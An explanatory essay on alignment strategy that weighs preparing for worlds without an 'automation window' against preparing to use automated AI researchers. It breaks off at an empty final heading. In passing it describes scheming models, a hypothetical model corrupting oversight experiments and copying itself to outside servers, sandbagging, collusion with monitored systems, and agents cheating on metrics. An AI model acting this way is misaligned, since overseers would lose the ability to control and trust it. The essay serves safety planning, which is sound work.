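# Risks of planning all alignment work for worlds without an automation window

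## What the automation window is and why its length matters

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. Today people direct this research, with growing help from AI. Future systems may be able to do most of it themselves. The automation window opens when AI can safely do much of this research, and closes when any AI system becomes dangerous, meaning capable of escaping human control with catastrophic results. The window could last for years, or it could never open if AI becomes dangerous first.

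The length of the window matters to anyone deciding what to work on now. A person has little reason to spend a year on a problem that an AI system will soon solve in a week, but that year of work could be very valuable if no such help is coming.

### From running experiments to choosing the questions

Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. For example, a researcher might train a language model with a deliberate hidden flaw, then measure which methods find it. Other parts look more like philosophy, such as deciding what would count as enough evidence that a new kind of system is safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these empirical and conceptual research. Experiments and formal proofs give little help in judging conceptual research, so people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it, and their record at that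 is poor. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about automating empirical research, and he expects that to help automate conceptual research.

Automation also comes in degrees. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes these degrees by comparison with a typical employee's career. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. In alignment research, an AI system at the lowest level runs an experiment to a colleague's instructions. At a higher level, it receives the question "does this model conceal what it knows?" and designs the experiments. At the highest level, it decides whether concealment is the right thing to study this year. An automated researcher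 is an AI system that carries out research projects, from design to write-up, with limited human direction, though it need not choose its own questions.

Carlsmith sets a higher bar with the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, though people may still supervise and check it. He aims for this milestone because such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that does what people intend. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then use it to build the superintelligence faster. They might be able to build the MVP even if they had no hope of building an aligned superintelligence unaided.

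### How a window opens and closes

An automation window requires AI systems that can do alignment research and a way for people to get that work out of them safely. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, so someone would probably have had systems with that ability for at least a while before control was lost. But those systems might be scheming, that is, covertly working against their developers' efforts to control them. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. The field is young and might have too few examples to train on, or nobody might put in the tedious work of setting the systems up. People can overcome several of these obstacles with effort, so when the window opens depends partly on what they do in advance.

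When the automation window closes depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops: AI labour speeds up the development of more capable AI, and it also improves people's ability to handle that AI. If fast AI labour drives the first loop while safety work waits for scarce human experts, the time for safety work will run out unless developers hold back capabilities development. Holding back keeps the window open longer, but developers could still waste it by giving the automated researchers too little computing power or too few staff.

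Three invented stories show how different the results can be.

In a no-window world, dangerous AI arrives before safely automated alignment research, or together with it. For example, a laboratory might never have an automated researcher that it can safely use. Its current model can run experiments but makes too many mistakes to manage a project. The next model, trained in a few months, could do the work of the whole alignment team, but tests show it corrupting experiments on how to oversee it, and within weeks copies of it are running on servers outside the company.

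In a short-window world, the automation window lasts weeks or months. Suppose that in January a laboratory has a system that runs alignment experiments its staff can check and trust. By September, its engineers have used the same system to build a model that nobody knows how to control. The laboratory runs a great many experiments in those eight months, though its staff spend the first three months building tools to check results and arguing about who may start a project.

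In a long-window world, automated researchers can work on alignment for a year or more before AI becomes dangerous. In one such world, AI systems reach the level of a good staff researcher, and then progress slows because further gains require chip factories that take years to build. For four years, laboratories run thousands of automated researchers, discover which findings fail to replicate, and start again where necessary. By the time stronger systems arrive, automated researchers have developed most of the methods for controlling them.

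### Window length and timelines

Most published arguments about how to divide effort concern timelines, meaning how long it will be until transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) arrives. The length of the automation window is a separate quantity, because the window covers only a period near the end of that time.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares three scenarios in which the full automation of AI research and development arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, people have little time to use controlled AI labour before superintelligence, whereas in the 2045 scenario they might have a substantial amount of human-level AI labour to use before that point.

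The link is an assumption that later arrival tends to mean slower progress at the end. Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs and more chip production. The faster of these loops will probably be automated earlier, so an early take-off would be driven mostly by software improvements and move quickly. Second, if each step up in intelligence is difficult and expensive, the steps take longer both before and after full automation.

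These are decent reasons to expect a tendency, but it is easy to think of exceptions. Suppose full automation arrives in 2027 and the leading developers then agree to stay at that level for two years while automated researchers work on alignment. The window would be long even though timelines were short. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, though the idea has some support inside the industry. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed.

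Now suppose that progress stalls until 2045 because one idea is missing, while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. Once someone finds the idea, the existing hardware lets the first system built on it go from below human ability to far above it in a few weeks. In this scenario, timelines are long but there is no window. Forethought argues that today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human text, and that a system that arrives early is especially likely to descend from them. A system that arrives late might be of a less familiar kind. An argument for planning around 2027 therefore supports planning around no-window worlds only when combined with the linking assumption.

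### The hedging argument and leverage

The hedging argument is that people doing alignment research today should aim at no-window worlds, even if they think such worlds are unlikely. If a long window opens, automated researchers will redo or overtake most of today's alignment work, so that work will change little. If no window opens, the only alignment work available will be what people have finished by then.

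That last step depends on leverage, which is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given scenario turns out to be the real one. Leverage leaves out how probable the scenario is. The expected value of a piece of work *w* combines the two, summed over scenarios *s*:

EV(*w*) = Σ P(*s*) × L(*w*, *s*)

Suppose a researcher gives the no-window world a probability of 20% and the long-window world 80%, ignoring everything in between. A new method for detecting deception in models would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if there is no window, and by 0.1 points if there is a long one, because AI would soon have invented it anyway. Its expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28 points, most of which comes from the less likely world. A system for checking AI-produced research might be worth nothing without a window and 0.3 points with a long one, for an expected value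 of 0.24, so the detection method is the better choice. If the researcher lowers the no-window probability to 10%, the detection method drops to 0.19 and the checking system rises to 0.27. The hedging argument therefore works only if no-window worlds are likely enough, work aimed at them has high leverage there, and other work has low enough leverage in long-window worlds.

Leverage also varies from person to person. Forethought measures it by multiplying the risk someone can remove by the value of the future this would save. Its two estimators put that value 29% and 54% higher if full automation arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, so someone choosing on leverage alone should favour the 2027 scenario only if they can remove correspondingly more risk there. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start at once probably can and that funders probably can't, because large sums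 are hard to spend well quickly. It calls the note rough and says its estimates might have come out the other way on a different day.

### How far the automation of AI research has gone

The leading laboratories now publish figures on their own automation. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps). Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share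 of the agents' output. That share is a weak measure, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, but it is consistent with OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The same month, Anthropic published an index of AI-led research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, where AI "leads", a system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's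 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

More recently, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate, as quoted by the Indian Express, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are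 included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling, though people may overestimate their own gains, and faster coding doesn't speed up the slower steps of research. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A test by the research institute Epoch AI also found limits to what AI can do. According to the institute's *Our latest work*, its staff gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and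 GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs in November 2026, and none of the models met the standard for an employee.

Almost all of these figures are self-reported or rest on data that a company chose to share. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures also cover AI research in general, of which alignment is a small part. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, and some safety research needs more expertise than computing power. Even so, Claude's 26% share across the company is weak evidence of its share of alignment research.

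The figures are better evidence about timelines than about the length of the window. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Faster capabilities research brings the window's closing date nearer and may bring its opening date nearer too, but nobody has published a measurement of which is moving faster.

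A researcher who fears that no automation window will open can reasonably prepare only for that case and trust colleagues to prepare for the others. But if those colleagues all reason the same way, a window could open with nobody ready to use it.

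## The case for concentrating on worlds without a window

The hedging argument tends to lead different people to the same answer, because little in it depends on who is reasoning. At its strongest it runs as follows:

1. If a long window opens, automated researchers will do far more alignment research than people can do before then.
2. If no window opens, the world will have only the alignment research that people did themselves.
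3. A unit of research adds less when there is already a great deal of it, so a unit of human work done now changes the outcome more in a no-window world than in a long-window world.
4. No-window worlds are likely enough for this difference in leverage to matter more than the difference in probability.

Therefore people doing alignment research now should aim at no-window worlds.

If there is a 20% chance of no window and an 80% chance of a long one, the case for concentrating on worlds without a window requires human work to have more than four times as much leverage in those worlds as in worlds with one. That depends mostly on how much AI labour a window would bring and whether that labour would make earlier human work redundant.

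### How much labour a window could bring

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* roughly estimates how much alignment research a cautious group of developers could automate with a one-month lead over its competitors. The group stops improving its systems just before they become dangerous and spends the month on alignment. If it had trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, those chips could then run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens (fragments of words) per second. If 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's time, the copies would do the work of 200,000 researchers.

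The essay equates each month of lead with 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. Accounting for machines working around the clock would roughly triple that total. With a larger model, trained in four months on 1,000 times the computation, the figure rises to 1.5 million researchers.

The essay acknowledges that the rate of 100 tokens is more or less made up. Even if the true rate were a hundred times worse, though, each month of lead would provide nearly 200 years of one researcher's work. A more serious weakness is that people may have to supervise the research, which would limit it to their pace. The essay gives the example of AI researchers who invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them while a human tries to work out whether one line of code creates a security hole.

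According to the essay, a "big chunk" of the value of alignment research comes from worlds where AI doesn't greatly speed up that research before the danger arrives, and a notable part comes from learning enough about the problem to make it easier to automate later. The first point is also a good part of the hedging argument. If human work makes the problem easier to automate, a large supply of AI labour could make that work more valuable.

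### Whether human work adds to AI output or multiplies it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and AI does whatever part people don't. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the AI's work limits progress. The better they understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI.

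In a long-window world, the value of extra human research depends on whether AI's work adds to it or multiplies it. Suppose people will have done 100 units of research by the time AI could take over, and one more research group would raise this to 110. In a no-window world, the group increases the total by 10%. In a long-window world under the additive model, AI contributes another 10,000 units, so the group raises the total from 10,100 to 10,110, or about 0.1%. Under the multiplicative model, AI produces 100 units for every unit of human understanding, so the group raises AI output from 10,000 to 11,000, also an increase of 10%.

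If equal percentage increases are equally valuable, then under the additive model the group has about a hundred times more leverage in a world without a window than in a world with one. Under the multiplicative model, it has the same leverage in both worlds, so it should prepare for the more likely one.

The truth could easily lie in between. With the same 20% and 80% probabilities, the two worlds contribute equally to the expected benefit when a 10% increase in human understanding produces a 2.5% increase in AI output, because 0.2 × 10 equals 0.8 × 2.5. The hedging argument succeeds if the increase in AI output is smaller than that and fails if it is larger. Nobody has measured this effect, and Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified.

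Some kinds of human work probably multiply AI output more than others. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory can be worth having, because people can use it to tell a future AI system what to work on and rely less on the system's own judgement. He has in mind subjects such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which might take people decades to make useful. Running an experiment that any competent automated researcher could repeat in an afternoon is much less likely to multiply AI output.

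Nesov's claim drew two objections. Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines still make such research perhaps ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work with immediate applications, and a flawed theory could send the AI systems in the wrong direction. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody must choose to give the unfinished research to the AI workforce, and the work may be wasted if the leaders of the AI companies don't respect it. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the objections mean that human research has to be both correct and well regarded before AI systems can usefully build on it.

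In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) writes that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judgement in this work in the 18 months from March 2026 to about September 2027. One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel predicts that AI systems won't need expert direction for long. On this view, the lasting constraint is whether people can oversee stronger models well enough to use them without a catastrophe, so researchers should work on oversight.

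These views are compatible if human direction matters most in the first months of a window and less as the systems improve. Then AI labour would far outweigh today's work in a window of several years, but in a window of eight months most of the AI research would still depend on what its human managers understood at the start. The hedging argument is therefore weaker when applied to short-window worlds, which a comparison between no window and a long one omits.

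### What carries over from the case for short timelines

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects four of the other arguments for planning for short timelines: neglectedness, predictability, the concentration of risk in early scenarios, and the ease of changing plans later. These arguments concern when powerful AI arrives, which is only loosely linked to how long the window lasts, so each needs a separate check before it is applied to no-window worlds.

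The neglectedness argument for focusing on short timelines partly applies to no-window worlds. Delaney reasons that if powerful AI comes soon, fewer people will get the chance to work on AI safety, so each of them contributes more. A no-window world in 2028 would fit this description, but one in 2045 might come after two decades of work by a large field, with governments and philanthropists involved. Every no-window world lacks AI labour, but the hedging argument already includes that, so adding it under neglectedness would count it twice.

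The predictability argument for working on short timelines mostly doesn't apply to worlds without a window. If powerful AI is two years away, people can guess which companies will build it and roughly how, and plan their work around that. *Timelines to what?* adds that they also know which political leaders will be in charge. But a window can fail to open because capabilities jump suddenly, perhaps with an unfamiliar kind of system, and that is one of the harder cases to prepare for. Predictability is a reason to work on the no-window worlds that might arrive soon and look like the present.

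The argument about where the risk lies carries over best from timelines to windows. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall should expect much of the danger to come from unusually short timelines. The typical catastrophe might then happen on a timeline shorter than 80% of those the person considers possible. The same can hold for windows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without a window and 5% with a long one. If no-window worlds have a probability of 20% and long-window worlds 80%, they contribute 10 and 4 percentage points of risk respectively, so over 70% of the danger comes from the less likely case. A point of risk might still be easier to remove in long-window worlds.

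The same reasoning can lead a pessimist to the opposite conclusion. Delaney also describes "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming you will draw the cards you need. Someone who expects catastrophe in most futures may do better working on the futures where success is possible, and those tend to have longer timelines. If alignment is too hard for people to solve without AI help, human work would have almost no effect in a world without a window either.

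Of the reasons for planning around short timelines, the ease of changing plans later applies least well to planning for worlds without a window. A person who prepares for powerful AI in 2027 and reaches 2029 without it can switch to a longer plan, having lost little. It is harder to notice in time that a window is coming. The clearest sign is that automated researchers are already doing safe and useful work, and by then the window has opened and the time to use it is running out. Changing plans at that point might take up little of a four-year window, but it could take up a large part of an eight-month one.

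A commenter on Delaney's post argued more simply that people should do the work for short timelines first, because it has to happen now if timelines are short, and little is lost by doing the other work later if they are long. Applied to automation windows, this would mean doing no-window work today and leaving window preparation until a window appears. The advice is sound only if the preparation can wait, and Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a community, which can't be rushed at the end. Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, similarly objects to moving resources from present research to the last stage before powerful AI, because some of the work takes years however many people join in.

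How much weight should these considerations get? Delaney finds the reasons for shorter timelines only a bit stronger than those for longer ones, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, meaning a date with a 30% chance that powerful AI arrives before it. *Timelines to what?* tilts further. It starts from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will fall, and then adjusts for leverage:

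| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The least likely period becomes the most important one to work on, as the hedging argument predicts for no-window worlds. But this result depends mostly on the multipliers, which come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay warns that they are quite possibly "totally wrong". Nobody has published similar multipliers for windows of different lengths.

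### How likely no-window worlds are

The hedging argument also works only if no-window worlds are reasonably probable. One forecaster expects AI to speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. A tenfold speed-up means that a field makes ten years of progress, at today's pace, in one year.

The forecaster chose five areas of safety research: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), AI control (ways to use a system safely even if it is working against its users) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five areas of capabilities research were pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, training data, efficiency, and the software that lets models act as agents. Each area received a score from 1 to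 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed it up more easily. The scores combine the forecaster's own ratings with those of three AI models, with more weight on the forecaster's. Averaging them within each group gives these results:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
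| Available data for training AI on the field | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.5** |

Scores vary a lot within each group. Alignment theory scores lowest of all, at 4.0, because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9 and AI control scores 5.8, both higher than pre-training algorithms, which score 5.4 because experiments on them need so much computing power. So a window might open for control research well before it opens for theory.

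The forecast depends heavily on feedback. Without that factor, the averages would be nearly equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. A commenter argued that capabilities research will lose some of its advantage in feedback once AI systems can handle week-long tasks, because developers will then need long, difficult tests to tell whether a new system is better, while many safety experiments can stay short. The commenter exempted work on efficiency, which leaves capabilities unchanged, and pre-training, which already has a good measure of progress that is easy to obtain. If the objection is right, the forecast may be more accurate for the next few years than for the period just before AI becomes dangerous.

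The forecaster spent about a week on the question, claims little certainty, and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The model also leaves out human bottlenecks, partial automation and how easily many workers can share a task. Better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

Even if the forecast is right that capabilities research will speed up before alignment research, the length of the gap is still unknown. In one of the forecaster's illustrations, capabilities research reaches the tenfold speed-up in 2030 and alignment research reaches it in 2032. Capabilities would then advance by twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace in those two years, which could easily produce dangerous AI before the window opens. If the gap were two months, they would advance by less than two years' worth, and a window might still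 open. The forecast is therefore a reason to take no-window worlds seriously, but it isn't enough to determine whether their probability is 10% or 50%.

The forecaster also concludes that, because the order isn't fixed, safety researchers should build tools now for automating their own work and find clearer measures of success for it, which differs from the hedging argument's conclusion. Someone who accepts the forecast could respond by preparing for a world without a window or by trying to make a window more likely.

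### Who makes the argument

Most published reasoning of this kind is advice to individuals, and most of it concerns timelines. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* asks readers to write down how likely they think human-level AI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do in each case, and how much risk each plan would remove. It then tells them to follow the plan with the highest product of probability and impact. The essay mainly warns that newcomers without research experience rush into short-timelines work where they can achieve little, so for many of its readers the method favours a longer plan. It also asks them to consider how the field would change if everyone followed the method, but leaves the answer to them.

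*Timelines to what?* similarly works through one person's decision about whether to take a master's degree. Delaney discusses where a community should put its resources, but recommends only a modest tilt towards short timelines and wants people in different positions to specialise in different timelines. None of these sources proposes that the whole field should plan for no-window worlds, and no identifiable school of thought advocates that policy.

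Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes closer to advising the field. He describes five plans, A to E, for worlds with less and less willingness to deal with the danger, and estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has little support and limited computing power. The team uses what it has to get safety research out of AI systems and to prepare to hand the work over to them, so even this plan needs an automation window of some length.

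## The case for preparing now to use automated researchers

The alignment researcher Erik Jenner shares the worry behind the hedging argument but responds to it differently. He works on interpretability and on detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal process. Future AI could probably do a good part of this research, and people might not need the results to use the first such systems safely. If both are true, he would do better to wait until AI can speed up the work.

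Jenner suggests changing the kind of work people do now, rather than aiming at worlds where automated researchers never arrive to help, as the hedging argument recommends. Some of the new work would make early systems safe to use. His example is control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to get round them. Other work would address problems that early AI will handle badly but that matter for aligning later systems. Ideally, solving such a problem lets AI do further research safely. For instance, people may have to define precisely what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour before AI systems can search for explanations that meet the definition.

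Jenner has two reservations. Conceptual work is hard to do without experiments, so people may need to run some now even if AI could run them later. He also doesn't much trust his forecasts of which research AI will take over first, so he would adjust the field's current mix of work but not transform it. When someone suggested that doing research by hand also teaches people how to automate it, he agreed, but thought this purpose too would call for a different type and amount of experimental work.

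The case for preparing also depends on how much time an unready field would lose. In the eight-month window described earlier, the laboratory's staff spent three months building tools and arguing about who could start a project. If they had built the tools and settled that question beforehand, they would have had eight months of research instead of five, or 60% more. In a four-year window, the same delay would take up about 6% of the time. Preparation therefore makes the most difference in short windows, if people prepare the right things.

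### Automating a pipeline and automating research

The most detailed plan for preparing comes from Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), he imagines a developer running thousands of copies of a system about as productive as a top researcher. Because no copy is more capable than one person, people should be able to monitor and control each one. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI becomes the best or worst technology ever built.

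Hobbhahn thinks it is a bad plan to wait for an automated researcher and then tell it to "solve alignment". The developer might have no good reason to trust it, and the request is too vague. People would also struggle to judge its plans unless they had already thought carefully about how to do so.

He distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, with small adaptations. In research automation, AI takes over more and more of the research itself, including coming up with ideas.

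Evaluations, which test how a model behaves, illustrate the difference. Language models already write simple sets of test questions. Hobbhahn's next step is a pipeline in which they build complex simulated environments. After that, AI agents would improve those environments around the clock. People would decide which dangers to test for, and that would be the last task to be automated. Hobbhahn imagines a million simulated environments, and thinks specialised systems could maintain them at least one model generation before AI could automate AI research in general.

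He expects pipelines to help some fields much more than others. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has a clear objective. Interpretability involves repetitive work, such as labelling the features found inside a model. But progress in scalable oversight depends so much on new ideas that he expects pipelines to make little difference there for now.

In 2025, Hobbhahn doubted that AI was ready for research automation. He expected it to progress from well-scoped projects lasting 30 minutes to ones lasting four hours, then to poorly scoped projects lasting eight hours or more, and finally to projects lasting months. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its system could do some well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Those tasks were long enough to fall late in Hobbhahn's sequence, but people were still scoping them, so it was still worth preparing well-scoped work.

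### Pipelines ready for each new model

Hobbhahn wants safety work to benefit from new models immediately, the way a coding assistant improves as soon as its developer plugs one in. His main example is a pipeline for trusted monitoring, in which one AI system checks another for signs of harmful behaviour.

Before a new model is ready, a safety team builds tests for serious misalignment and for whether the model would collude with the systems it monitors. The team also develops a way to detect sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on a test) and prepares procedures for the model to carry out, such as attacking other models to find their weaknesses. When the model arrives, the team checks for sandbagging first, since sandbagging could make the other results worthless. It then establishes either that the new model is a trustworthy monitor or that a smaller model the team already trusts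 can monitor it. If the misalignment tests also go well, the team starts using the model in the prepared procedures, which immediately improves safety.

Safety teams inside AI companies would be the main users of automated researchers, though outside evaluators could run many of the same tests. A team without a pipeline for using them has to build one while the new model is already in use. Meanwhile, its colleagues are developing the next model without the safety improvements the current one could have provided.

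### Metrics that can sort thousands of proposals

Once automated researchers can produce thousands of proposals, the people in charge will have little time to understand each one, so they will need measures that separate real progress from work that only looks good. Hobbhahn warns that AI systems might try to game these measures, for example by pretending to be aligned. He therefore wants people to set aside resources for working out which strategy a model might be using against them.

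A commenter on his post suggested three defences: keeping part of each test private, scoring every result with three to five models from different laboratories, and sending a random 1–2% of cases to human reviewers. At that rate, 5,000 proposals would mean 50 to 100 human reviews, which a small team could manage. It is less clear whether such a sample would catch the failures that matter.

In the forecast described earlier, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026), unclear feedback is a main reason safety research speeds up later than capabilities research. The forecaster recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with a measurable score and building benchmarks that measure how well AI performs safety research.

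*takes on automating alignment* (2026) gives the example of removing harmful material from a model's training data. An AI agent could try many filters and keep those that reduce misalignment most per item removed. Because the agent might cheat, researchers would keep the final test out of its reach and plant traps to detect rule-breaking.

Anthropic did something similar in a study published in August 2026, using AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent took one failure and tried to improve a model's score on a set of benchmarks by changing its training. The agents raised the scores without reducing the model's other abilities. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic detected cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded those cases.

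This is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when it has metrics. But people had chosen well-studied failures and supplied the scoring. Hobbhahn says interpretability researchers have struggled for about five years to agree on how to evaluate an entirely new approach. AI could quickly propose many such approaches, but nobody would have a reliable way to rank them.

### Written projects and unfinished agendas

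When carrying out a project takes little effort, deciding what to do becomes a larger share of the work. Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing up projects for AI systems to carry out later. This approach suits research made up of many independent experiments better than research where each step depends on the last.

"Find out whether models conceal what they know" is too vague to assign to an automated researcher. A well-scoped version might be to train twenty models to hide a particular fact, try four named detection methods on each, and report how often each method succeeds and how often it wrongly flags an honest model. A human manager could give this project to an agent on the first day of an automation window. Without a stock of such projects, automated researchers would have to wait for instructions or choose their own questions.

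Automated researchers would also need to know what people have already tried. The forecaster recommends that safety researchers publish failed experiments and internal notes, and record their brainstorming sessions, because there is far less public data on safety research than on capabilities research. According to Africa, Anthropic has identified a shortage of context and tools as the main remaining obstacle to automating its own work.

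Nesov argues that AI systems can take up incomplete theories, which extends this from projects to whole research agendas. He thinks the argument applies less to interpretability and AI control, which could plausibly have practical uses soon anyway. One respondent added that before people can hand over an approach, they need a way to verify it and some information about whether it will ultimately work.

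Jurkovic pointed out that someone must choose to give the agenda to the AI workforce. He concluded that researchers should make their work credible and get wide agreement on how it would help, and that those who want to supervise AI agents should build recognised credentials or good relations with the companies. He also advised delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort, but noted that this can conflict with his other advice because such projects may be especially good for winning recognition.

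### Methods that improve with more computing power

During an automation window, a company or funder might have far more money and computing power than it has skilled people to use them. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars of computing power into a predictable increase in safety. Writing a better description of how a model should behave might help once, but spending more on the same task wouldn't keep improving the model.

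A more promising candidate is to train a monitor against a second model that keeps finding new ways to evade it. Hobbhahn thinks that, with the right setup, a developer could spend over a million dollars on this training and reliably improve the monitor's accuracy. But the developer would first need a large and varied set of realistic environments, and he considers getting them the biggest obstacle to building good monitors.

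He also suggests a way to find such methods. A funder gives a small organisation $2.5 million: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run costs about twice as much as the one before, and the largest costs $200,000. If safety improves steadily with each doubling of cost, the funder pays for larger runs. Otherwise, the organisation closes or tries something else. Without such evidence, a funder with a billion dollars to spend during a window would have to guess which method to fund.

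### Staff and institutions ready to direct many agents

In *Building AI Research Fleets* (2025), Ben Goldhaber and Jesse Hoogland argue that organisations are falling behind what AI can already do, a gap they call an "institutional overhang". They compare research to manufacturing, where factories gained from machines by dividing a craftsman's job into specialised steps and then had to develop new management and quality control. They expect a similar change in research, with specialised agents reviewing literature, running experiments and analysing results, while each human researcher acts as a research director who answers requests for guidance from AI project leads.

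Few researchers have practised that job. Goldhaber and Hoogland recommend that individuals spend time every week automating parts of their own work. They want organisations to put one person in charge of automation, keep documentation that AI systems can use, and treat early mistakes as a chance to improve quality control. They also warn against using AI blindly, because much of its output is bad. An organisation that skipped this practice could have excellent automated researchers and still fail to read their results.

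Several commenters thought the picture of a fleet was too specific. One expected safety researchers to use an eccentric mixture of scripts, plug-ins and agents, as financial firms do. Another thought the safety community could learn most of what it needs from people automating other fields, and that a shortage of funding was the bigger obstacle. These are reasons to avoid committing to one organisational design, but practice would still be needed, since somebody would have to adapt the lessons to research in which success is hard to recognise.

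Funders also need to change how they work. Ajeya Cotra formerly led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that over 80% of the funder's grant money paid for salaries, and that in a few years most of it might need to pay for AI labour. Junior staff there typically find an opportunity and persuade a manager, who then persuades someone higher up. Cotra doubts that this process would work for a billion-dollar decision to fund automated research. She wants funders to keep testing how well AI can do their grantees' work, so that they recognise when to spend heavily.

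### Agreed access to models and computing power

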